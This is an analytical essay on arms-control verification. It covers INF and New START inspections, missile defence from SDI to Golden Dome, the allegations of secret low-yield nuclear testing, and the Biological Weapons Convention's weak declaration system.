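Coe and Vaynman think the INF negotiators moved from inspections that would have exposed too many military secrets to ones that could verify the treaty without doing so. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused because it expected them to be used for spying. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might have learned about stealth aircraft and radar. From 1986 they concentrated on a single factory and a sensor that could identify a banned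 missile without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals' objections to inspections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is convincing, but the new inspection plan arrived at about the same time as Gorbachev, so it is hard to say whether Brezhnev's government would have accepted it.

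The same conflict between openness and security also affected other agreements. In the early 1930s British officials opposed inspections of their army and air force partly because they feared that France would see how weak Britain was. Warships were easier to limit because spies and newspapers could watch the shipyards. In Iraq, the office that had concealed weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who examined its work could have learned how to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman believe that an agreement would have prevented the 2003 war if this conflict had not existed. That seems too confident, because Washington had made Saddam's removal its policy whether or not he disarmed.

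### Weapons that blend into civilian life

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how the conflict between openness and security varies across 24 kinds of military technology. It considers how easily an observer can tell a weapon from its civilian counterpart, which determines how closely inspectors must look. It also considers how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, because inspecting something used everywhere gives away more secrets.

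To include both considerations in the numerical example, suppose inspectors need access to only 30 per cent of sites when satellites and spies can easily recognise the weapon, and 60 per cent when they cannot. As before, the state can safely open 80 per cent of its sites if the technology has few uses and 40 per cent if it is widely used.

| | Few military and civilian uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
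| **Easy to tell from civilian technology** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: access of 30–80% works | Warships and aircraft: 30–40% works |
| **Hard to tell from civilian technology** | Nuclear technology: 60–80% works | Biotechnology since 1953, drones and cyber weapons: nothing works |

The examples and their places in the table come from Vaynman and Volpe, who call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". Of the five technologies they put there, only biotechnology is covered by an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

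A uranium enrichment plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to see which. But nuclear plants are few and separate from other industries, so a visit to one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets from nuclear sites, but they raised no concern about the rest of the country's defences and saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb. By contrast, thousands of companies own equipment that could serve either a vaccine or a weapons programme, and an inspector thorough enough to rule out weapons work would see much commercially valuable research.

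This explains much of the gap between nuclear and biological arms control, but probably not all of it. The chemical industry is also enormous and its products could help a weapons programme, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is because armed forces keep chemical weapons apart from their other equipment, so inspections reveal few military secrets. They say the same about biological weapons, however, which suggests that something else also matters. It may be quantity, because an army must store many tons of nerve gas to fight with it, while a biological programme can start from a tube in a freezer.

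The United States proposed a freeze on nuclear missile numbers in 1964 without success, but agreed to limits with the Soviet Union in 1972. The two studies disagree somewhat about what made the agreement possible. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think missiles had also become easier to recognise, because armies moved them into hardened silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. Both changes probably helped.

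### What inspections did to beliefs

Inspections had their clearest effect on American estimates of Russian forces. In the 1980s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would hide spare mobile missiles and add them to its forces in a crisis. START therefore limited the spares and kept inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory. By 2010 the Americans had counted these missiles as they entered and left service for fifteen years, and were confident enough to give up both measures. Russian weakness also contributed, because factories that had once made dozens of missiles a year were making fewer than ten. An inspector at Votkinsk said months could go by without a missile to inspect.

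Some Americans thought the government had become too trusting. *New START*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, called the new rules "not even a pale reflection" of those in START. It argued that checks should become stricter as arsenals shrink, because a few hidden weapons then matter more. The reasoning is sound, but a country allowed 1,550 warheads would gain little from hiding a few more.

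American officials could trust the numbers Russia reported under New START even when they distrusted Russia more broadly. From 2014 the State Department accused Moscow of breaking the INF Treaty, but until 2022 it still found Russia in compliance with New START. In 2019 General John Hyten, who commanded American nuclear forces, praised the insight New START gave him into Russia's arsenal but warned about new Russian weapons the treaty did not cover.

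Inspections seem to have done much less to persuade either government that the other meant well. Russia was still within New START's limits when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. An expansionist state has no reason to break a nuclear treaty if its plans do not require more nuclear weapons. Russia's conclusions from its own inspections are harder to judge because few of its internal assessments are public. But it used nearly its full quota of inspections, so it presumably found them worthwhile.

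### How the INF Treaty ended

The right to inspections under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it had no treaty right to inspect. Washington later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia admitted the missile existed but said its range was 480 kilometres, just below the limit.

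In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had disguised its tests of the 9M729 missile. The INF Treaty allowed a country to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, even at banned ranges. Coats said Russia had fired the 9M729 over a long distance from a fixed launcher, then over a short distance from a mobile one, hoping the combination would look legal. The United States published little of its evidence, but its NATO allies supported its conclusion.

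In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container and launcher to foreign military officers. American officials stayed away, saying that looking at a parked missile could not show how far it could fly. They were right, but their absence made it easier for Moscow to claim that Washington had already decided to leave the treaty. Trump had in fact announced the previous October that he would withdraw, partly because the treaty barred the United States from building missiles that China was free to build.

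Russia's most serious complaint concerned American launchers in Romania and Poland, built to fire missile-defence interceptors. American warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from essentially the same launcher, so Moscow argued that the sites could secretly become offensive. Washington replied that the land version lacked the software and equipment needed to fire a Tomahawk. Satellite images could not settle the dispute, and Russia had no right to inspect the sites.

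The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher similar to the one in Romania. American officials said the two launchers were not the same, but Russia cited the test as proof that it had been right. The test showed that the launcher could be adapted, but not that the United States had adapted those in Europe. Each government could believe the worst about the other's equipment because neither had a way to check it. Inspections might have resolved the dispute over the launchers fairly easily, but establishing a missile's range would have been harder without access to test records.

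### The suspension of New START

The two governments agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions imposed over Ukraine were keeping its inspectors out of the United States. The State Department answered that Russia had "everything it needs" to carry out inspections, including visas and flight routes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia then called off a November meeting of the commission that handled disputes under the treaty. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia refused to reschedule because of American conduct over Ukraine, a reason largely unrelated to visas.

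In January 2023 the State Department said for the first time that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections. It still thought Russia had probably been under the 1,550-warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess had been too small to matter militarily, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The department thus kept its complaint about access separate from any claim that Russia was secretly expanding its arsenal.

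Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the following month. He objected to letting Americans into Russian nuclear bases while, he said, the West was helping Ukraine attack them. Ukrainian drones had struck a bomber base at Engels in December 2022. His argument fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well, because inspectors can learn things at a base that would help an attacker. But inspectors would have learned fairly little about Engels that satellites didn't already show, and Russia had stopped inspections months before the attack. Moscow probably also wanted to punish Washington for arming Ukraine.

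After suspending New START, Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits but soon stopped sending notifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. In June 2023 the United States called the suspension "irresponsible and unlawful", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*, and withheld its own notifications in response. Two years after the suspension, American officials said they could no longer determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024.

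### Why nothing replaced it

New START expired on 5 February 2026, fifteen years after it took effect, and its terms did not allow a second extension. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Lewis and Stein point out that his offer covered the treaty's numerical limits but not its definitions or inspections, so Russia could have done more or less what it liked. Accepting it would still have committed Putin publicly to a ceiling, with little immediate disadvantage to Washington.

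Trump called New START badly negotiated and said he wanted a better treaty. American officials had argued since his first term that a new agreement should include China and cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and its new types of long-range weapons. China's arsenal has grown quickly since then, which strengthens the officials' case against a limit negotiated with Russia alone. China refuses to join because its arsenal is still much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals, and Russia says that if others join, Britain and France should too.

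Russian officials say the United States wanted to be free of limits. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, said that Washington had ignored Putin's offer and claimed a "free hand", according to Sputnik's *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026). He also repeated an old complaint that the United States had unlawfully excluded several dozen launchers and bombers from its total. New START let a country convert launchers so that they no longer counted, and its rival could not veto the method. But Lewis suspects that the American navy could reverse its conversion of submarine missile tubes fairly easily, so Russia's worry is reasonable even if its legal complaint is weak.

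The two governments have not agreed publicly on whether they had an informal understanding. In February, American press reports described a handshake deal to respect the old limits for six months while talks began. American officials denied it, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. By late September, the Kremlin's spokesman was saying talks should have begun "yesterday".

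In November, the same month Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, the American ambassador to NATO said a new treaty including all the nuclear powers was possible, according to РИА Новости. A treaty among so many governments would take years to negotiate even if China wanted one.

DeCamp wrote in September that neither Russia nor the United States showed any sign of having deployed extra warheads or launchers since the treaty expired. Satellites would probably reveal many new silos or submarines, but they would not reveal extra warheads on missiles already in service. Each country could once check for those by choosing a silo and asking the other to open it.

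## Weapons research that nuclear inspections did not cover

An inspector who looks into an open silo learns how many warheads the missile carries that day. New START and the treaties before it counted launchers and left most research alone. Such counting could not settle the suspicions caused by work on missile defences and by experiments on the nuclear explosives inside warheads.

### How a defence can help an attacker

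Missile defence alarms nuclear rivals, even though an interceptor cannot destroy a city, because it may work much better after a first strike than before one. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads, and its rival has 200 interceptors that each hit their target 70 per cent of the time. If the state fires everything, the interceptors stop about 140 warheads and 860 get through. If the rival attacks first and destroys all but 50, it can aim four interceptors at each warhead the state fires back. A warhead gets through only if all four miss, a chance of 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent, so the rival has roughly a two in three chance of stopping all 50.

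A missile defence that would barely weaken a full attack might still persuade the state that owns it that it could attack first and survive the reply. A rival that fears this may build more warheads or plan to fire as soon as its radars detect incoming missiles. Either step also makes the state with the defence less safe, as in the spiral model.

The calculation is fragile because it assumes an almost perfect first strike and interceptors that fail independently. Decoys also change the result a lot. If each of the 50 warheads flew with four decoys that the defence could not distinguish from warheads, the 200 interceptors would face 250 objects and about 22 warheads would get through. But the officers who must guarantee retaliation tend to assume that the other side's defence will work, even though the officers who would have to rely on that defence tend to assume it will fail.

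According to Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, the US intelligence community judged in the early 1980s that Moscow would have little confidence in its defences against a full American attack. It thought Moscow would still value them against the weaker American retaliation that might follow a Soviet first strike.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 dealt with the problem by keeping both sides almost undefended against ballistic missiles. From 1974 it allowed each country one site with no more than 100 interceptors. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States soon shut its site in North Dakota.

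### Reagan's research programme

President Ronald Reagan disliked relying on the threat of retaliation. On 23 March 1983, in a speech published as *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan 1983), he asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He described the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) as long-term research that would respect the ABM Treaty, and said the United States wanted neither military superiority nor political advantage. He also admitted that defences paired with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy. Earlier in the speech he had said the United States must modernise its offensive weapons.

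Soviet leaders immediately accused Reagan of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after an American first strike. The accusation fitted other evidence they could see, since the United States was building more accurate long-range missiles and was about to put missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet targets at very short notice.

The dispute reached a crisis in October 1986 at Reykjavik, where Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* records the final American offer, under which neither country would leave the ABM Treaty for ten years and both would continue the research, development and testing that it permitted. Gorbachev wanted testing confined to laboratories. The American wording mattered because the Reagan administration had claimed since 1985 that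 the treaty allowed some tests of new defences in space, which Moscow and several of the treaty's American negotiators denied.

Reagan also offered to share the technology. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share milking machines. In *The Reykjavik File*, a guide to the American and Soviet records of the meeting, Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) call the offer apparently sincere and suggest that Gorbachev could have accepted it and left Reagan to face the objections of his own military. Those likely objections were also a good reason to doubt the offer, because the technology did not yet exist and later presidents would have had to hand it over. Gorbachev's adviser Georgy Arbatov told the American negotiators that their proposals needed "an exceptional level of trust".

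### What Soviet officials thought in private

Podvig's evidence comes mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. They suggest that Soviet leaders denounced SDI before anyone in their government had studied it. The commission that supervised weapons production held about twenty meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and none was about the American programme. A committee under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov then concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes of laser or particle-beam weapons before about 2000. Soviet engineers knew the difficulties because in 1978 they had abandoned their own attempt to destroy warheads with lasers.

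The Soviet defence industry welcomed Reagan's speech more than anyone else did. In July 1985 it won approval for two large research packages, one on ground-based defences and one on space weapons. The stated goal was to be ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed a shield of its own. Few of the projects were new. The space package included a laser weapon from 1976 and even the Mir space station, probably because the label "anti-SDI" made money easier to get. The industry had used the American programme to win support for its own research, much as Ovchinnikov had used American biology.

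The Soviet Union nearly embarrassed itself in May 1987, when it launched a giant rocket carrying a mock-up of the laser station while Gorbachev was campaigning against weapons in space. Officials had cancelled the mock-up's targeting experiments three months earlier because they looked too much like weapons tests, and the Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. A software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. That November, Gorbachev admitted for the first time that his country was doing basic research similar to SDI, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Researching Space Defenses, Gorbachev Says*. He said it would never build such a system.

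Two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat the missile shield planned under the American Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). By July 1987 the ministries had a list of fairly cheap ones. Missiles could burn their engines for a shorter time, or rotate so that a laser could not keep heating one spot. They could carry decoys or warheads that glided through the upper atmosphere. Other weapons would attack the satellites the shield depended on. By the end of that year, Soviet leaders had stopped treating SDI as an obstacle to arms cuts.

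Podvig concludes that SDI slowed disarmament and strengthened the Soviet officials who wanted confrontation. He also finds no sign that it seriously strained the Soviet economy, contrary to a popular American account of how the Cold War ended. Savranskaya and Blanton emphasize fear more. They write that Gorbachev saw SDI as a possible step towards a first strike, a fear that dated back to Hitler's invasion, although his scientists had told him he could counter it cheaply.

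Both accounts can be right. Gorbachev may have worried less about a working shield than about an arms race that neither government could stop, and Podvig finds that Soviet political leaders doubted they could control their own defence industry. The claim that SDI would soon disarm the Soviet Union was propaganda, in that the government's own experts did not believe it. But Soviet officials acted in secret on the belief that defences and offensive missiles had to be limited together, which shows that this belief was sincere. However, Kataev's papers are one official's incomplete collection, and they record decisions and budgets better than private fears.

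### After the ABM Treaty

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He said the treaty stopped the country from defending itself against terrorists and states such as North Korea. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The United States then installed missile interceptors in Alaska and California, and had 44 by the end of 2017.

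One of the new nuclear weapons that Putin unveiled in March 2018, a glider called Avangard, appears to descend from a 1987 Soviet project called Albatros, which engineers flew twice in 1990. Russia tested the glider again in 2004 and described it then as a response to American defences. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty therefore cannot explain why Moscow wanted such a weapon, though it may explain why Moscow finished it. Podvig notes that Soviet planners had meant to use their countermeasures only if arms talks failed or the United States left the treaty. Putin, however, presented the new weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, accept his account and say that the withdrawal gave both Russia and China a powerful reason to develop weapons that could evade defences.

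American missile defences in Europe caused a longer dispute. In 2007 the Bush administration planned to put ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, and said they were meant to stop missiles from Iran. It offered to let Russian officers visit, and to leave the system switched off until Iran had missiles that could reach Europe. President Barack Obama cancelled the plan in 2009 in favour of smaller interceptors on ships and in Romania and Poland. NATO declared in 2012 that its defences were not directed against Russia and would not undermine its nuclear deterrent. Russia wanted a legally binding guarantee, with limits on the interceptors that it could check. The United States refused to let Russia restrict a defence against other countries, and the Senate would probably have rejected a treaty with such limits.

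Some later American decisions gave Russia less reason for suspicion, and others gave it more. In 2013 the Pentagon cancelled the only interceptor planned for Europe that was designed to stop long-range missiles, citing cost, delays and the threat from North Korea. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Moscow did not regard the change as a concession. He had a point, because the Pentagon had its own reasons for the change, as Khrushchev had for his troop cut of 1960, which won little American trust. After the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, Russian officials recalled that Obama had once linked the European defences to the Iranian threat and asked why the work was continuing. Washington answered that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. In 2020 an American warship used an improved version of one of the smaller interceptors to destroy a mock long-range missile near Hawaii.

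The American argument that its missile defences do not threaten other states' nuclear deterrents is strong for Russia. If the United States fired four interceptors at each incoming warhead, its 44 could engage 11 warheads, and Russia had about 1,550 deployed under New START. The two dozen interceptors at the Romanian site are also badly placed to catch Russian missiles, which would fly to America over the Arctic. The argument is weaker for China. When Bush left the ABM Treaty, China had only about twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States, so a few dozen interceptors might have stopped any that survived a first strike. China has far more now, and its officials can say that American defences were one reason for the expansion.

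### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far more ambitious missile defence, which he later named Golden Dome. The order called for protection against missiles of every kind, including those of Russia and China, with some interceptors in space and ways to destroy missiles before launch. American officials had argued for twenty years that their defences were only against small arsenals, and the order dropped that argument.

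In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilising and objected to both the weapons in space and the plan to hit missiles on the ground. China's foreign ministry said that the project had strong offensive implications and urged Washington to abandon it. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder that month, while Moscow was courting Trump, and called it a sovereign matter for the United States. Russian officials were more critical by 2026. In August 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said that the project included offensive strike capabilities despite its declared purpose, according to RIA Novosti. In October another Russian diplomat told the United Nations that it was proof of aggressive American aims in space, the Russian state news service Vesti reported. Moscow seems to adjust its complaint to suit its diplomacy, but the order does include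 strikes on missiles before launch.

American officials have since described a smaller system. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the first stage would protect against attacks by weaker states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). That stage should be complete by 2028 and would mostly link existing systems. A second stage would follow by 2035 with new technology, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Guetlein expects to spend $185 billion in ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put the cost of carrying out the whole order at $1.2 trillion over twenty.

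The two figures also correspond to two possible American intentions, and Chinese and Russian planners have to guess which one will prevail. They have little information, because the Pentagon refused even to brief the CBO on the design. Meanwhile, twelve companies have passed a first round of ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

Lamb and Grego do not expect an effective defence against long-range missiles, but they think the project is dangerous anyway. Rivals have to decide years ahead how to respond, based on what they think the defence might become. In the earlier example, the state with 50 surviving warheads must decide before it knows whether the interceptors will hit 70 per cent of their targets or 7 per cent.

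Supporters answer that a president has a duty to protect the public, and that Russia and China were expanding or renewing their arsenals before Trump gave his order. They can add that Russia still keeps interceptors around Moscow and that China has tested its own. These are fair points about hypocrisy, but they do not make it more believable that the United States would stop at the first stage. It could make that more believable by accepting a cap on the number of interceptors, as it did in 1972. A government that wanted only to stop a few North Korean missiles would lose little by accepting a cap, provided that North Korea's arsenal stayed small.

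### Experiments without a full explosion

The United States last carried out a full nuclear test in 1992, and China in 1996. Both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that year, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. The treaty has not come into force because nine countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, China and Russia, are not parties. Russia ratified it but withdrew in 2023 to match the American position. Russian officials blame Washington for the delay, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In the meantime, the big nuclear powers have voluntarily refrained from testing.

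Weapons scientists still need to know whether old warheads work, and they use subcritical experiments to find out. They crush plutonium with chemical explosives and record how it behaves, using too little plutonium, or too loose an arrangement, to sustain a chain reaction. If 100 atoms split and cause 90 more to split, which cause 81 more, and so on, the reaction dies out after about 1,000 atoms have split and releases almost no energy. The United States has done more than thirty such experiments since 1997, in tunnels deep under the Nevada desert.

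If each generation is larger than the last, the reaction is supercritical and the energy released grows extremely fast. Here is the energy that a chain starting with one atom and doubling each time would release.

| Doublings | Approximate nuclear energy released, as TNT |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8 grams |
| 60 | 8 kilograms |
| 70 | 8 tons |
| 80 | 8,000 tons |

The United States counts all four as nuclear explosions. Yet after 50 doublings, the chemical explosive packed around the plutonium would have released far more energy than the plutonium did. Someone listening from another country could not tell that experiment from a subcritical one. Satellites would not help much either, because both kinds of experiment need the same tunnels, cables and trucks.

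Governments may also disagree about what they promised. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, says that all the negotiators of the test ban understood it to forbid any self-sustaining chain reaction. But Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, say that the negotiators chose not to define a nuclear test in the treaty. If Rodgers and Bermudez are right, a Russian or Chinese laboratory might conduct a very small explosive test without believing it had broken the treaty.

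### Accusations of secret testing

In 2019 the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency said that Russia was probably carrying out low-yield nuclear tests. Since then, the State Department has expressed similar concerns about Russia and about activity at Lop Nur, China's test site. Both countries deny breaking the moratorium on nuclear testing.

On 30 October 2025 Trump said that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with others. Few people knew what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that he had given the job to the Pentagon, although the Energy Department tests warheads, and that his senior officials did not clear up the confusion. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin nevertheless told his officials to draft proposals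 on possible preparations for Russian tests. In *Experts*, experts interviewed by Losey (2025) warned that full American tests would lead other countries to test and catch up. The United States has done more than a thousand tests and China 45, so China has much more to learn from another test.

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, the State Department official Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the explosion and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and said Washington was inventing an excuse for its own tests.

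DiNanno said that China had used decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. The best result on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller. In hard rock, the reduction is about 20 to 40 times. A 300-ton explosion would look like one of about 4 tons in salt, or 8 to 15 tons in hard rock. Rodgers and Bermudez think that Lop Nur suits the method because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock.

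The treaty's worldwide network of sensors can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more. Near a known test site, scientists can compare new signals with old ones and may be able to detect explosions of a few tons. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, said that its network had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart on the day in question, but that the data were not enough to determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, found one signal that could have come from an explosion or a natural earthquake. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite pictures from before and after the date and saw no significant change at the tunnels they examined. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish research institute, noted that no other government had confirmed the charge, though it fitted earlier speculation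 by independent experts.

The public evidence does not prove the accusation, though the American government may well have better evidence that it has not released. Its motives are mixed. The Chinese reading is easy to understand, because DiNanno made the charge just after mentioning Trump's testing announcement, but American suspicions of Lop Nur were published six years before Trump wanted to test. China's denial doesn't settle the question either, since China could deny the charge whether or not it was true. No archive comparable to Kataev's papers is open on this subject for any of the three countries.

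Even a confirmed explosion would not show what China intended. Rodgers and Bermudez list four possible explanations: making warheads safer, designing smaller ones, learning to recognise other countries' hidden tests, and an accident. An accident is more plausible than it sounds, since in 1957 an American safety test in Nevada unexpectedly exploded with the force of 500 tons of TNT.

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a large chemical explosion underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated a decoupled test of the kind China allegedly hides. The research was sensible, but if the United States had not announced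 it, a foreign analyst who picked up the signal could reasonably have suspected a secret test.

### Visits to test sites

Rodgers and Bermudez propose that the United States, Russia and China visit one another's test sites. Measurements that the United States and the Soviet Union made in 1988 are an encouraging precedent. Many American officials believed in the 1980s that the Soviet Union was breaking a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150,000 tons. Michael Krepon recalls in an article collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* that this argument kept the treaty stuck in the Senate. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions at close range. The results helped confirm what many seismologists had been saying, that Soviet tests had looked bigger than they were because the rock at the Soviet site carried shock waves better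 than the rock in Nevada. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), citing CNN, reports that China suggested mutual visits in meetings with American officials in 2026. They discussed American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Sputnik reported that the Americans were also willing to talk about test sites, but that China still refused any talks that might limit its arsenal. The discussions were informal, and Trump and Xi did not take up the idea when they met in September. China had already shown some openness in March, when it took diplomats from nearly twenty countries around a nuclear plant in Chongqing, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, though it gave up very little by doing so because the plant is retired.

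A guided tour of Lop Nur would not reveal what happened there in 2020. Visitors could learn more about future experiments if the hosts let them put a radiation detector beside the chamber, because a supercritical experiment gives off far more neutrons and gamma rays than a subcritical one. The hosts would have to be sure that the readings revealed nothing about their warheads. The same concern led the New START negotiators to let crews cover warheads during inspections.

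The test-ban treaty would let inspectors search a suspicious area without waiting for an invitation, but only once the treaty is in force. In November 2026 its organisation was rehearsing such a search in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than sixty countries. Floyd told Kommersant that he was troubled to hear governments treat a return to testing as a possibility.

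## Declarations without inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention

Unlike the test-ban treaty, the BWC is in force, but it provides for no inspections. Its members rely on yearly declarations, consultations and complaints to the UN Security Council, and they have tried twice to add stronger measures. The first attempt collapsed in 2001, and the second was nearing its end-of-2026 deadline.

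### A ban based on purpose

Members of the BWC promise never to make or keep microbes or toxins in types and quantities that they cannot justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Because the treaty does not list forbidden microbes, it also covers those that nobody had discovered or made in 1972. The drawback is that finding anthrax does not prove a breach, whereas finding a single banned missile would have proved a breach of the INF Treaty.

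Members had nine months to destroy any weapons they held. They must also ban such weapons in their own law, and they may not help anyone else acquire them. Under Article X, members commit to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful biology, which matters a great deal to poorer countries. The ban does not mention the use of biological weapons, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited it, but in 1996 the members agreed that any use would break the BWC as well.

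Britain had wanted a stricter treaty. Its draft banned weapons research and would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate at once when a state said an enemy had attacked it with disease. The matching drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in August 1971 included neither provision. Soviet governments had long treated foreign inspectors as spies. American officials doubted that anyone could check a ban on research, and they wanted to keep their own defensive work. The United States had also already given up its biological weapons, so they saw little to lose in a treaty without inspections.

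### Yearly declarations

In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce suspicion, and they widened the exchange in 1991. They call the declarations confidence-building measures. A government fills in six forms covering:

- its high-security laboratories and its biodefence programme
- outbreaks of infectious disease
- its policy on publishing research
- its laws on biological weapons
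- any offensive or defensive programmes it has had since 1946
- its vaccine factories

The declarations are politically but not legally binding, and many governments do not submit them. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, reports that 47 members had never submitted one as of December 2023, and that only just over half had done so in recent years. Governments may also keep their declarations from the public. In 2011 only fifteen members, including the United States and Britain, published theirs, though more do now.

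No official body assesses the declarations' contents or asks about gaps. The treaty's support office has three full-time staff, according to Yassif, Korol and Kane in the same collection, and the BWC's annual budget is about $1.5 million. The Soviet Union submitted declarations from 1987 without mentioning its weapons programme. In 1992 Russia used the form on past programmes to admit to offensive work, but American officials thought the account badly incomplete. Even an honest declaration is useful mainly to readers who already trust the state that made it.

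### Consultations and complaints

A member that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V. Cuba was the first to request a formal meeting, in 1997. It said that an American government aircraft had sprayed a crop-eating insect over the island the previous October. The United States replied that the pilot, who was flying to Colombia, had only released smoke to make himself visible to a Cuban airliner. Members met in Geneva that August, and about a dozen governments sent in opinions. Most saw no proof of a link between the flight and the insects, but the chairman reported that the meeting could not reach a definite conclusion because of the technical complexity of the subject and the time that had passed. Nobody at the meeting had the authority to collect evidence.

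Under Article VI, a member can complain to the Security Council and ask for an investigation, which all members of the convention must assist. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto an investigation, so a complaint is of little use against them or their close allies. Russia made the first such complaint, in 2022, in the dispute over laboratories in Ukraine.

The UN Secretary-General can also investigate if a government reports that someone has used biological weapons. No Secretary-General has done so, according to Yassif and her co-authors, and the power does not cover suspicious research.

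### The protocol that failed

After the Gulf War and the Soviet revelations, members started work on a verification system. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts examined 21 possible measures, from satellite pictures to continuous monitoring of factories. They found that no single measure would be enough, but some combinations could help. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in Geneva in 1995, and in 2001 the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, presented a complete draft of about two hundred pages.

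His draft would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites. A new organisation would have made short visits, with notice, to declared sites picked at random. It could also have asked governments to explain anything unclear in their declarations. If a member accused another of cheating, the organisation could have sent investigators to the suspected site with the approval of its executive council. Hosts could have covered equipment and papers unrelated to the treaty.

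On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said no redrafting could save it. The United States argued that the protocol would miss some cheaters and endanger its biodefence programme and its drug and biotechnology companies, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2012). American officials also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls on biological equipment, controls that several developing countries wanted to abolish. Most other governments thought the protocol could raise confidence and still protect legitimate secrets.

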